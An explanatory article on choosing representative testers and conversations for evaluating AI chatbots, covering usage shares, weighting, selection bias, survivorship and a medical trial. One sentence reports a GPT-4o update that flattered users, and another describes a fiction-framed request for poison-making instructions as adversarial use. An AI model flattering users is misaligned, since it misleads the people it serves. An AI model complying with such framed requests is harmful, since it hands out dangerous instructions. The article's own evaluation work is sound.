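# Representative sampling of users for evaluating AI models

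## The four kinds of use and how common each is

People try out an AI model before and after its release, and developers, regulators and outside researchers use the results as evidence of how the model behaves. Representative sampling of users means choosing those people and their conversations so that the evidence also holds for everyone else who uses the model. Pollsters and medical researchers have the same problem with voters and patients. Sampling is more complicated for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which use a large language model to answer typed messages, because the same person may ask for a recipe and, hours later, for comfort, and the model may do well in the first conversation and badly in the second.

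Four groups make up most of the *tester pool*, the people whose interactions with a model are used to evaluate it. A developer's own experts test the model on problems in their fields and are meant to represent knowledgeable users who would notice a wrong answer. Red-teamers are hired to try to get forbidden output from the model, and developers treat them as representative of malicious users. Paid panels rate or compare answers and are meant to represent the general public. Finally, a developer can switch a small fraction of its real users to a new model and watch the results, assuming that these users resemble the rest. Only this last group is close to a random sample of real use, and even that sample may cover only one country, one subscription plan or one two-week period.

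Whether a pool is representative depends on the *target population*, which is all the usage that an evaluation is meant to describe. This usage is counted in a stated unit (people, conversations or messages) and falls roughly into four kinds.

*Casual use* consists of short, low-effort requests that give little context, and users do little to check the answers. For example, someone types "can dogs eat grapes" into a phone and reads only the first line of the answer. *Tool-oriented use* means using the model to complete a defined task, as when an accountant pastes in a spreadsheet and asks why two totals disagree. It includes work that a person delegates to an agent, a model that carries out a chain of steps on its own. *Relational use* means using the model for company, emotional support, personal advice or role-play, often over long or repeated conversations, as when a man spends his evenings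 talking about his divorce with a chatbot. *Adversarial use* is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail or break its rules, for instance by asking for a short story in which a chemist explains, with quantities, how to make a poison.

Casual use is defined by effort and the other three kinds by purpose, so a five-word question about a breakup could count as casual or relational. Anyone measuring how common each kind is first needs a rule for classifying such cases.

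### One person, several kinds of use

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that each kind of use has its own kind of user. If each did, recruiting testers would be simple. The study surveyed 202 people, half of them users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as an assistant for tasks, and half users of Replika, which its maker markets as a companion with a name and an avatar. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week and for at least a month.

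Respondents ranked sixteen roles that the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the highest rank. As expected, ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, with a mean of 14.2, and Replika users ranked "friend" highest, with a mean of 13.0. But both groups also ranked "advisor" high (12.9 for ChatGPT users and 10.6 for Replika users), and Replika users gave "assistant" and "partner" the same mean rank, 10.0.

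Interviews with 30 of the respondents, 15 from each group, showed how the overlap arose. Nearly all the Replika users (14 of 15) came mainly for companionship, but about half of them also used the app for practical things such as help with writing or practice in a foreign language. Of the ChatGPT users, 13 of 15 treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third had also come to confide in it. One man first asked ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later turned to it for emotional support. Another, a 23-year-old student, started talking to it about his isolation after moving to a new city. Most people in both groups said "please" and "thank you" during tasks and chatted about how to spend an afternoon. Manoli and colleagues could not classify these exchanges as either companionship or productivity.

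The study cannot say how common this crossing over is. The researchers found their respondents on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research, and in Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups, and a third of fifteen people is five people. A larger survey points the same way, though. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, questioned 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked those who used chatbots at least weekly about five purposes. The shares who reported each purpose at least occasionally were:

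- practical tasks, 91%
- collaboration and planning, 75%
- personal and emotional support, 31%
- deep and meaningful conversation, 25%
- role-play and character-based interaction, 14%

The five figures add up to about 236%, so the average weekly user reported between two and three of the purposes. Enock and Margetts drew their respondents from Prolific, matching them to the country's population on age, gender and region but not controlling for self-selection. They warn that such people are probably more comfortable online than the general public. That could inflate all five shares, but it is harder to see how it could explain why users reported several purposes each.

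The sample has to match the public's mix of uses, because a pool can match the public in age, sex and occupation and still miss much of what people do with a model. For example, a programmer who agrees to test a model will mostly bring code, because she thinks that is what the test is for, and will leave out her late-night conversations.

### From kinds of use to an overall failure rate

Suppose that an evaluator has settled on one unwanted behaviour, such as inventing a source. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations (or of another stated unit) in which the behaviour occurs. It will usually differ between kinds of use, so the evaluator treats each kind as a *stratum*, a group to sample and report separately. The overall failure rate is then

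R = Σ W_s r_s

where r_s is the failure rate within stratum s, W_s is the share of the target population that falls in that stratum, and the sum runs over all the strata. The shares must add up to 1, so every conversation has to belong to one stratum and only one.

Leaving adversarial use aside for now, suppose that 60% of real conversations are casual, 35% tool-oriented and 5% relational, with failure rates of 3%, 2% and 12% (all invented numbers). Then R = 0.60 × 3% + 0.35 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 3.1%. Suppose the developer then has its own engineers run 1,000 test conversations, of which 850 are tool-oriented, 100 casual and 50 relational. At the same failure rates, the test finds 17 + 3 + 6 = 26 failures, or 2.6%. The two results differ only because the engineers' mix of conversations doesn't match real use.

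A *weight* is the factor by which the evaluator multiplies each sampled case so that its group counts as much as it does in the target population. It equals the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each casual conversation in the example gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, each tool-oriented one about 0.41, and each relational one exactly 1. The weighted failures total 18 + 7 + 6 = 31 in 1,000, or 3.1%, as before. Weighting requires some sampled cases in every stratum, since otherwise there is nothing to multiply, and it requires knowing the shares W_s.

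### The measured shares

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives the fullest account of ChatGPT use. The economists sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no human read the messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, games and role-play 0.4%, and computer programming 4.2%. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

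The 1.9% figure surprised people because Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use in the *Harvard Business Review* earlier that year. Chatterji and colleagues point out that he worked from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles. People post about conversations that moved them but seldom about having ChatGPT shorten an email, so the ranking probably reflects what people find worth posting more than how common each use is.

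ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even 1.9% of them is roughly 340 million messages. If one in a thousand of those drew a harmful reply, there would be about 340,000 harmful replies a week.

There is also reason to suspect that the true share is somewhat higher. The study leaves out users under 18, users who were not logged in, users who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. People probably delete or shield intimate conversations more readily than requests for recipes, though that is a guess. And when human annotators checked how the language model had sorted 149 messages from a public collection, they found that it had assigned too few to self-expression, the group that contains both relationships and role-play.

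The study doesn't use the terms "casual" or "tool-oriented". Its closest equivalent is a second classification of the messages, by what the user wanted: 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither. Asking ChatGPT to produce something resembles tool-oriented use, but that category also includes casual requests, such as a birthday verse that the user requested in five seconds and never reread. Casual use is defined by low effort, and topic and intent are weak indicators of effort, so an evaluator can get only a rough figure for casual use from these numbers.

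The study's messages are now more than a year old, and its topic shares are averages over a period when usage was changing fast. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of consumer messages kept falling until December 2025, based on OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users and that 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026 involved making, analysing or finding images and other media. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

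Claude's mix of uses differs from ChatGPT's. The Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) classified conversations from one week of February 2026. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, personal use made up 42% of conversations, up from 35% in November 2025, and coursework made up 12%. Tasks that belong to computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35%. That category is broader than ChatGPT's "computer programming", but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 35% and 4.2%. The two products have different users, so sample weights that suit one would be badly wrong for the other.

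"Personal" here means only that a conversation served neither work nor study, so the 42% should not be read as relational use. In the June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), personal conversations most often ended in an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%). Many of them must be casual.

The mix of uses also varies with the day and with how long people have been users. In the June report, the personal share of Claude conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when emotional support and medical questions became more common and business letters and slide decks less so. Requests about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. In February, 44% of the newest Claude users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The earlier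 users' conversations also succeeded more often. A developer that samples its traffic from Tuesday to Thursday, or tests on its most loyal customers, will therefore overrepresent work.

Even within one company, how common each use appears depends heavily on which products are counted. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, counts only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI expects it to understate business and technical uses. Programming may be a large part of how people use OpenAI's models even if it is a small part of how they use ChatGPT.

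### What the choice of unit does

Relational use is 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT study, or 2.3% with games and role-play added, while 31% of weekly users in the British survey seek personal support at least now and then. The two sources differ in country, date and wording, but most of the distance probably comes from counting messages in one case and people in the other. A simple identity connects the two:

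share of messages = share of people × (relevant messages per such person ÷ all messages per average person)

If 31% of people send the 1.9% of messages that seek support, each of them sends, on average, about 6% as many support-seeking messages as an average user sends messages of all kinds. This makes sense because most people who confide in a chatbot also use it for everyday questions, such as asking about the weather.

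In *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, Bauschard quotes OpenAI's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of the people active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. Two people could each quote one of these figures accurately, and one would make the problem look seven times larger than the other.

In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. The two count equally in a sample of conversations, but the chat counts thirteen times as much in a sample of user messages, even though the output is of the same type.

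None of these sources reports hours, which may be the best unit for harms that build up with exposure. The invented figures from before can show why the unit matters. In this example, 1,000 conversations are 60% casual, 35% tool-oriented and 5% relational. A casual conversation has 2 messages and lasts 2 minutes, a tool-oriented one has 8 messages and lasts 16 minutes, and a relational one has 20 messages and lasts 64 minutes.

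| Kind of use | Share of conversations | Share of messages | Share of hours | Failure rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 60% | 24% | 12% | 3% |
| Tool-oriented | 35% | 56% | 56% | 2% |
| Relational | 5% | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| **Overall rate R** | **3.1%** | **4.2%** | **5.3%** | |

The bottom row shows that 3.1% of conversations contain the failure. Those conversations account for 4.2% of messages and 5.3% of hours of use. All three figures are correct, so if an evaluation reports "the failure rate" without a unit, readers have to guess which one it means.

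Published shares sometimes leave unclear whether they count conversations or messages. Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and then took one message from each, so a message in a two-message conversation was twenty times as likely to be selected as one in a forty-message conversation. Their reweighting, as described, restores each day's total number of messages but would not correct this. If this reading of their method is right, the 1.9% is closer to a share of conversations, and the share of messages would be higher when relational conversations run longer than others. At three times the length, for example, the share of messages would be about 5.5%, and the 340 million would grow accordingly.

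### The missing share for adversarial use

None of these classifications has a category for adversarial use. The 24 ChatGPT categories range from translation to recipes to "asking about the model" and are based on the capability the user wants, so the story about the chemist would be labeled as fiction. Anthropic divides use into work, personal use and coursework. The British survey lists five purposes, and few respondents would admit to adversarial use even if it were an option. Adversarial messages are presumably still in the data, spread among the other categories and very slightly inflating them. The ChatGPT study also excludes banned accounts, which is sensible for economists studying how people use the product but removes some of the users most likely to have attacked it.

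The W for adversarial use is therefore unknown, not zero. A developer could estimate it from its own refusals, bans and abuse reports, but an outsider can't work it out from these figures. Using the share of attackers in the tester pool as W would be much worse than leaving the stratum out, because a company that devotes half of its test conversations to attacks would be assuming that half of its customers are attackers.

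An evaluator can report the adversarial failure rate separately and show how much the overall rate, R, depends on the unknown share of adversarial conversations, W. Suppose the model fails in 2% of all other conversations and in 30% of adversarial ones. R is then 2.03% if one conversation in a thousand is adversarial, 2.28% if one in a hundred is, and 3.4% if one in twenty is. When W is below one in a hundred, it barely affects R, so not knowing it adds little error. For the same reason, R is almost useless as a measure of resistance to attack. If one conversation in a thousand is adversarial, halving the adversarial failure rate from 30% to 15% would lower R only from 2.03% to about 2.01%.

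## How a pool of careful or invested testers hides failures

The engineers in the earlier example measured too low a failure rate only because they brought the wrong mix of conversations, and weighting corrected that. Real testers usually differ from other users in other ways too. Careful testers write full prompts and check the answers. Invested testers have used the model often and for a long time, or they work for the company that makes it. Either quality tends to lower the measured failure rate, and weighting corrects only part of the error.

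### Uses that never reach the test

The simplest way to miss a failure is to leave out the users who run into it or the conversations where it happens. A company that tests a new model only on its own staff will see many coding requests, few late-night conversations about personal problems and almost no attacks.

Sometimes an evaluator removes casual users for a good reason. In its April 2026 survey, Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to as many as 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. It then dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions, because one or two sessions give a noisy picture of a person's habits. About 9,700 respondents remained. Anthropic acknowledges that this filter excludes people who open Claude once a week, and that some kinds of people were probably more likely to finish the survey. A developer that tested a model on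 these respondents would be testing it on regular users. Filters that remove low-effort participants from paid panels have a similar effect.

Computing researchers had this problem long before chatbots. *Who is in the sample?* (Salminen et al., 2022) reviewed 725 user studies published between 2013 and 2021 and sorted the participants into real users, who probably belonged to the technology's intended audience, and surrogates, who probably didn't. For example, students testing an app for home-care nurses would be surrogates. Of the 422 studies that tested a technology with a specific audience, 244 (58%) used real users and 178 used surrogates. The surrogates were students in 124 studies, crowdworkers in 42, and researchers in five. The other seven studies didn't disclose who the participants were.

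The review also gives a higher figure, 75% real users across all 725 studies, but this is less reassuring because of how the reviewers counted the other 303 studies. Those studies tested something meant for everybody, such as a search page, so the reviewers counted any participant as a real user. By that rule, an OpenAI engineer who tests ChatGPT is a real user. A student who stands in for a nurse counts as a surrogate, but an expert who stands in for a distracted parent does not. Salminen et al. also did not measure how much the surrogates changed the results, and they note that earlier researchers disagree about how serious the problem is.

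### Testers who repair failures

Suppose a casual user types "is this mole bad", gets a vague and falsely comforting answer, and closes the app. A careful tester with the same worry might get a good answer right away because she gives her age, the size of the mole and how long she has had it. Or she might get a poor answer at first, then a good one after she asks which signs mean she should see a doctor.

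A tester can prevent a failure or repair one after it happens. An evaluator who counts every bad reply in the transcript will find a repaired failure, but one who only asks the tester whether the conversation went well will miss it. Neither method detects a prevented failure, because the model never made the mistake.

The best evidence on repair comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was specific to the task, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Claude also judged whether the user had succeeded. A "verified" success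 also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison holds constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and the user's broad occupational group, so the gap doesn't simply reflect experts choosing different tasks. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a pool of testers with ordinary competence can be unrepresentative even if it includes no experts.

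The sessions that ran into trouble are more informative because they show what people do after something goes wrong. The researchers counted a session as troubled if the transcript contained firm evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, and experts in about 15%. Novices ended 40% of their troubled sessions without even partial success, compared with about 20% for users from intermediate to expert. Novices also gave up more often. Their troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

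These numbers probably overstate the effect of skill somewhat. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a skilled user can look like a novice when a session is going badly. The numbers also exclude the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal, which may include a good deal of casual use. And succeeding at a coding task is very different from, say, getting a good answer about a mole on your skin. Still, both groups had equal access to the model, and the users who knew more got many more of its failures fixed.

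### Users who have left

People who keep getting bad answers tend to stop using a product. Anyone who recruits testers from its current users, especially its loyal ones, will miss the people who left.

In an invented example, half of a model's new users ask about things it handles well and see failures in 2% of their conversations. The other half ask about things it handles badly and see failures in 10%. Everyone is equally active, so the overall failure rate is 6%. After six months, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second still use the model. The failure rate among those who remain is (0.8 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%) / 1.2, or about 4.7%, even though the model hasn't improved.

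Anthropic's *Learning curves* report compares long-standing Claude.ai users with everyone else, though it can't isolate this effect. It uses a sample of 1 million conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026, and counts users as long-standing if they had signed up at least six months earlier. Claude judged whether each conversation was successful, and the long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

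The researchers then checked whether these users brought easier work. When they compared conversations within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when they also held constant the model, the country and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The report's summary gives the success rate as 10% higher, which is a relative figure and sounds larger than the gap in points.

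There are at least three explanations for the remaining gap. The first is that people get better at using Claude by using it. Anthropic is most interested in this explanation, and the habits of long-standing users fit it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, they were 8.7 points less likely to just hand Claude an instruction, and they more often refined the result over several rounds. The second possibility is a cohort effect, meaning that people who signed up early were different to begin with, perhaps more technical. This is hard to dismiss because, as Anthropic mentions in a footnote, the sample week coincided with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The researchers found similar results however they defined a long-standing user, but any cut-off puts that week's newcomers among the newer users.

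Survivorship could also produce the gap, as in the invented example. Anthropic says it doesn't observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped using Claude. To separate survivorship from learning, it would have to follow the same accounts from their first week and keep the early conversations of those who left.

Which explanation is right matters little for choosing testers, because under all three a pool of long-standing users makes the model look better than it is for the whole user base. If these users have learned, they prevent or repair failures. If they were different from the start, the pool lacks people unlike them. If dissatisfied users have left, the pool lacks the failures they experienced. The explanation matters more for the remedy, since a developer can easily recruit newcomers but has to track down people who left.

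The gap is also modest. If half of all conversations came from long-standing users, a pool of only these users would overstate the success rate by about 2 points. But Claude, rather than the users, judged whether the conversations succeeded. A newcomer who believes a wrong answer and leaves may look satisfied, in which case the true gap is wider.

### Accounts that remember their users

ChatGPT and other chatbots can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. Two people who type the same words may therefore get different replies, and an evaluator who types them into an interface with no stored history may see neither reply.

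*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared chatbots' replies to real users with "offline" replies, generated with no memory of any user. The researchers recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's chatbot Gemini on Prolific. Each person logged in to their own account, pasted in thirteen prompts and copied back the replies. For the offline replies, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the programming interface to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. The other four came from two standard tests, of knowledge (MMLU) and moral judgment (ETHICS).

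On all nine topics, the models gave more varied recommendations in people's logged-in accounts than offline. When asked to recommend companies, they named Tesla 93% of the time offline but 35% of the time in people's accounts, and Patagonia 91% of the time offline but 37% in accounts. On one medical question with four options, the models chose each option in at least one account.

The researchers couldn't afford to put a whole benchmark to 800 people, so they simulated ten users for 514 of the MMLU questions by giving the model either part of someone's chat history or a short description of a person. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a chat history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline attempts. Gemini's scores with simulated users were consistently lower than any of its offline scores. The spread in scores between simulated users was about as large as the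 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

This is good evidence that blank-interface tests miss some replies that real users get, at least for models of that generation, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. It is weaker evidence about invested testers, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare old accounts with new ones. They also picked the four test questions because the answers varied even offline. And a chat product may differ from a programming interface in more than memory, such as in hidden instructions from the developer.

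It's also uncertain whether memory leads long-standing users to see fewer failures or more. They could see fewer if, for example, a chatbot has stored that a user is a nurse and gives her the precise answer that a stranger wouldn't get. But in the simulations for Gemini, added personal context lowered the scores, so testers with long histories could also run into failures that newcomers never see. An evaluator should therefore record whether memory was on and how old each account was. Memory might also explain part of the gap in Anthropic's tenure data, since Claude had persistent memory by late 2025 and the researchers didn't control for it.

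### The combined effect in one example

These numbers are also invented, but this time they include adversarial use. A model's real conversations are 60% casual, 33% tool-oriented, 5% relational and 2% adversarial. The developer's test pool is 10% casual, 85% tool-oriented and 5% relational, with no attackers. Testers also repair half of the failures they encounter, and the developer scores each conversation by how it ended.

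| Kind of use | Failure rate | True share | Failures per 1,000 real conversations | Pool's share | Failures per 1,000 pool conversations | Left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 4% | 60% | 24 | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Tool-oriented | 2% | 33% | 6.6 | 85% | 17 | 8.5 |
| Relational | 8% | 5% | 4 | 5% | 4 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 25% | 2% | 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **39.6** | | **25** | **12.5** |

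The true failure rate is 3.96%. The pool's unusual mix lowers the measured rate to 2.5%, and repair lowers it to 1.25%, less than a third of the true rate. The assumption that testers repair half of the failures is plausible, since troubled coding sessions ended in outright failure about twice as often for novices as for everyone else.

The developer now notices that the pool has too few casual conversations and weights it. The three kinds of use that the pool covers make up 98% of real conversations, so the weighted rate is

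(0.60 × 2% + 0.33 × 1% + 0.05 × 4%) / 0.98 = 1.77%

This sum uses the failure rates the developer recorded, which are half of those in the table. The result is a better estimate than 1.25% but still less than half of 3.96%, even though the developer knew the true shares exactly and did the arithmetic correctly.

If the testers had repaired nothing, the weighted rate would have been 3.53%, so repair accounts for about 1.77 points of the remaining error. Weighting can't recover those points because the developer recorded each repaired failure as a success, and multiplying zero failures by a weight of six still gives zero. The other 0.43 points are missing because the pool has no attackers, and so no adversarial conversations to weight.

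Weighting can hide the absence of users who have left. For example, the pool may contain plenty of relational conversations, but all from users whom the model treated well. Weighting these conversations to match the published share of relational use makes contented users stand in for the discontented ones who left, and the closer the match, the more convincing the result looks. Weighting by length of membership as well would help a little if some recent users are about to leave for the same reasons, but not if all such users have already left.

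### The general formulas

The same reasoning works without dividing use into kinds. Let y be 1 for a conversation that contains the failure and 0 for one that doesn't, and let π be the conversation's chance of ending up in the sample. In a large sample, the measured rate will be close to the average of π × y divided by the average of π. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, this gives

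bias = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The covariance measures whether failing conversations are more or less likely than others to enter the sample. It is zero when they are equally likely, and so is the bias. If failing conversations are less likely to enter, the covariance is negative and the model looks better than it is. This error is called *selection bias*, and it arises when the chance of being in the sample is related to the outcome measured.

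We can check this against the earlier example of users who left. Half of the users had a 0.8 chance of staying and a 2% failure rate, and the other half had a 0.4 chance of staying and a 10% failure rate, so the means are 0.6 and 6%. The covariance is the average of the products, (1.6% + 4%) / 2 = 2.8%, minus the product of the means, 0.6 × 6% = 3.6%, which is −0.8 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives a bias of −1.33 points, which lowers the measured failure rate from 6% to about 4.7%, as before.

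Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this kind of identity so that the effect of sample size becomes visible:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that the sample covers, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. The formula is exact however the sample was collected. In a truly random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and tends to be closer to zero the larger the population is, but nothing pushes it towards zero in a self-selected sample.

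Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same typical error, and the answer is close to

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose a developer collects a million conversations out of 100 million, so that f is 1%, and ρ has a magnitude of 0.005. The formula gives 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404, so a million self-selected conversations have about as much error as 400 random ones. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying in a large survey that they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential election. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as 400 from a random sample.

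The true failure rate in the example is 3.96%, so σ is about 0.195 and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.195, or 0.97 points. If ρ is negative, the developer measures 2.99%. The usual 95% margin of error for a million conversations is only about 0.03 points, so the developer would confidently report a range of 2.96% to 3.02%. Collecting more conversations in the same way would narrow the range around the wrong number.

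A correlation of 0.005 is a sizable defect here. It means that failing conversations have about a 0.76% chance of entering the sample and the others a 1.01% chance, so failing ones are roughly a quarter less likely to be included. Careful testers could easily produce a difference of that size. The 0.005 figure also doesn't carry over to a much smaller sampling fraction. If the million came from the roughly 18 billion messages that ChatGPT users were sending each week in mid-2025, a sample with no failures would have a ρ of only about −0.0015. It is usually safer to compare how likely failing and other conversations are to be included.

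In the worked example, the pool's mix alone produces an error of −1.46 points, before any repair. A random sample of about 180 conversations would typically have an error of this size, but the pool's error stays the same whether the pool holds ten thousand conversations or ten million.

Meng also shows how weighting changes the formula. It replaces ρ with the correlation between weighted inclusion and the outcome, which is meant to be smaller, but it also multiplies the error by a factor that grows as the weights become more uneven. In the worked example, the weights range from about 0.4 to 6 and that factor is close to 2, so weighting reduces the error only if it more than halves the correlation. It easily does so here, because the kind of use explains all of the selection bias in the example. In practice, nobody knows each conversation's true chance of inclusion, so the weights must be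 estimated. Meng warns that estimated weights are least reliable where that chance is small, because a small mistake there produces a very large weight.

A developer can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people left out. Pollsters learn the value after an election, and a developer could learn something similar by measuring the same failure in its real traffic after release. The formula also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. This assumption fails when the developer records a repaired failure as a success, so the effect of repair has to be added separately. In the unweighted pool, selection contributes −1.46 points and repair contributes −1.25 points, for a total error of −2.71 points.

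### When invested users expose more

Experienced users might find more failures than inexperienced ones, because they attempt harder tasks and know the model well enough to notice when it changes.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Long-standing users also write more demanding prompts. In the *Learning curves* data, the schooling needed to understand a prompt rose by almost a year for each additional year of membership. Long-standing users were more likely to be doing AI research or revising a manuscript, while the newest users asked for haikus and sports scores.

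Yet the long-standing users succeeded more often even before any adjustment. If hard tasks had been lowering their success rate, comparing people within the same task should have widened the gap, but it narrowed from 5 points to 3. On balance, these users seem to have brought tasks to Claude.ai that Claude handled well, as one would expect if people keep using a tool for the things it does well. This isn't conclusive, because the later adjustment for model, purpose and country raised the gap to 4 points.

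In the worked example, testers' tool-oriented conversations would have to fail 3.7% of the time instead of 2% for the pool to reach the true overall rate of 3.96%. If the testers also repaired half of all failures, those conversations would have to fail about 8.4% of the time, more than four times the ordinary rate. Tasks that hard exist, and specialists working near the limit of what a model can do may well see more failures than the public does. But the pool's failure rate would then reflect those tasks, and would match the public's rate only by coincidence.

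Careful users are more likely to notice the failures they encounter. The share of conversations with a reported failure is the failure rate times the share of failures that users notice and report. For example, if casual users encounter a failure in 4% of conversations and report a quarter of them, while experts encounter one in 2% and report 90%, then casual users report failures in 1% of their conversations and experts in 1.8%, even though the model fails casual users twice as often. A developer that counts complaints would conclude that experts expose more failures, but independent readers grading the transcripts would find more in the casual users' conversations.

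Invested users are the better choice for discovering that a failure exists, and for finding failures that occur only in difficult work or take knowledge to recognise, such as a plausible but wrong step in a proof. They are also well placed to notice changes from the previous version. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users, some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Invested users are a poor choice for estimating how often failures happen to everyone else, especially failures caused by a vague question or an answer that nobody checks.

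## What casual and tool-oriented users reveal

Casual users often leave out facts that the answer depends on. Suppose someone types "can dogs eat grapes" because her dog has just eaten a handful. The urgency depends on the dog's weight, how many grapes it ate and how long ago, but she mentions none of these. The model might ask her for these details, tell her when to call a vet, or treat the question as idle curiosity and suggest safer fruits. A careful tester would include the details, as in the earlier example of the mole, and so would never see how the model replies without them.

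Many tests leave out the unformed first message that a user sends. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks start from cases that somebody has already organized. Developers then cite the scores as if they also covered a patient's first message.

### A medical trial with ordinary users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a capable model's performance is lost when ordinary people use it. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, in groups that resembled the national population, and asked each person to act out one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right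 level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ and could ask it as many questions as they liked. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a later addition to the study, they replaced the participants with simulated users, which were language models instructed to play patients with no medical knowledge.

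| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used the chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

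The conversations failed at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. This drop of about 26 points came from what users typed or how the models interpreted it. Users then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models' suggestions help explain this, since they averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

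Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, and got correspondingly narrow answers. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who tried only one of those messages would have recorded either a success or a dangerous failure.

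The 60-point drop in the table's first column probably overstates how much of the problem came from users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The second column is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one level of care, and the drop there was about 12 points.

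The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they didn't have. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or less fully out of fear. The data come from August to October 2024, so the three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would do better too.

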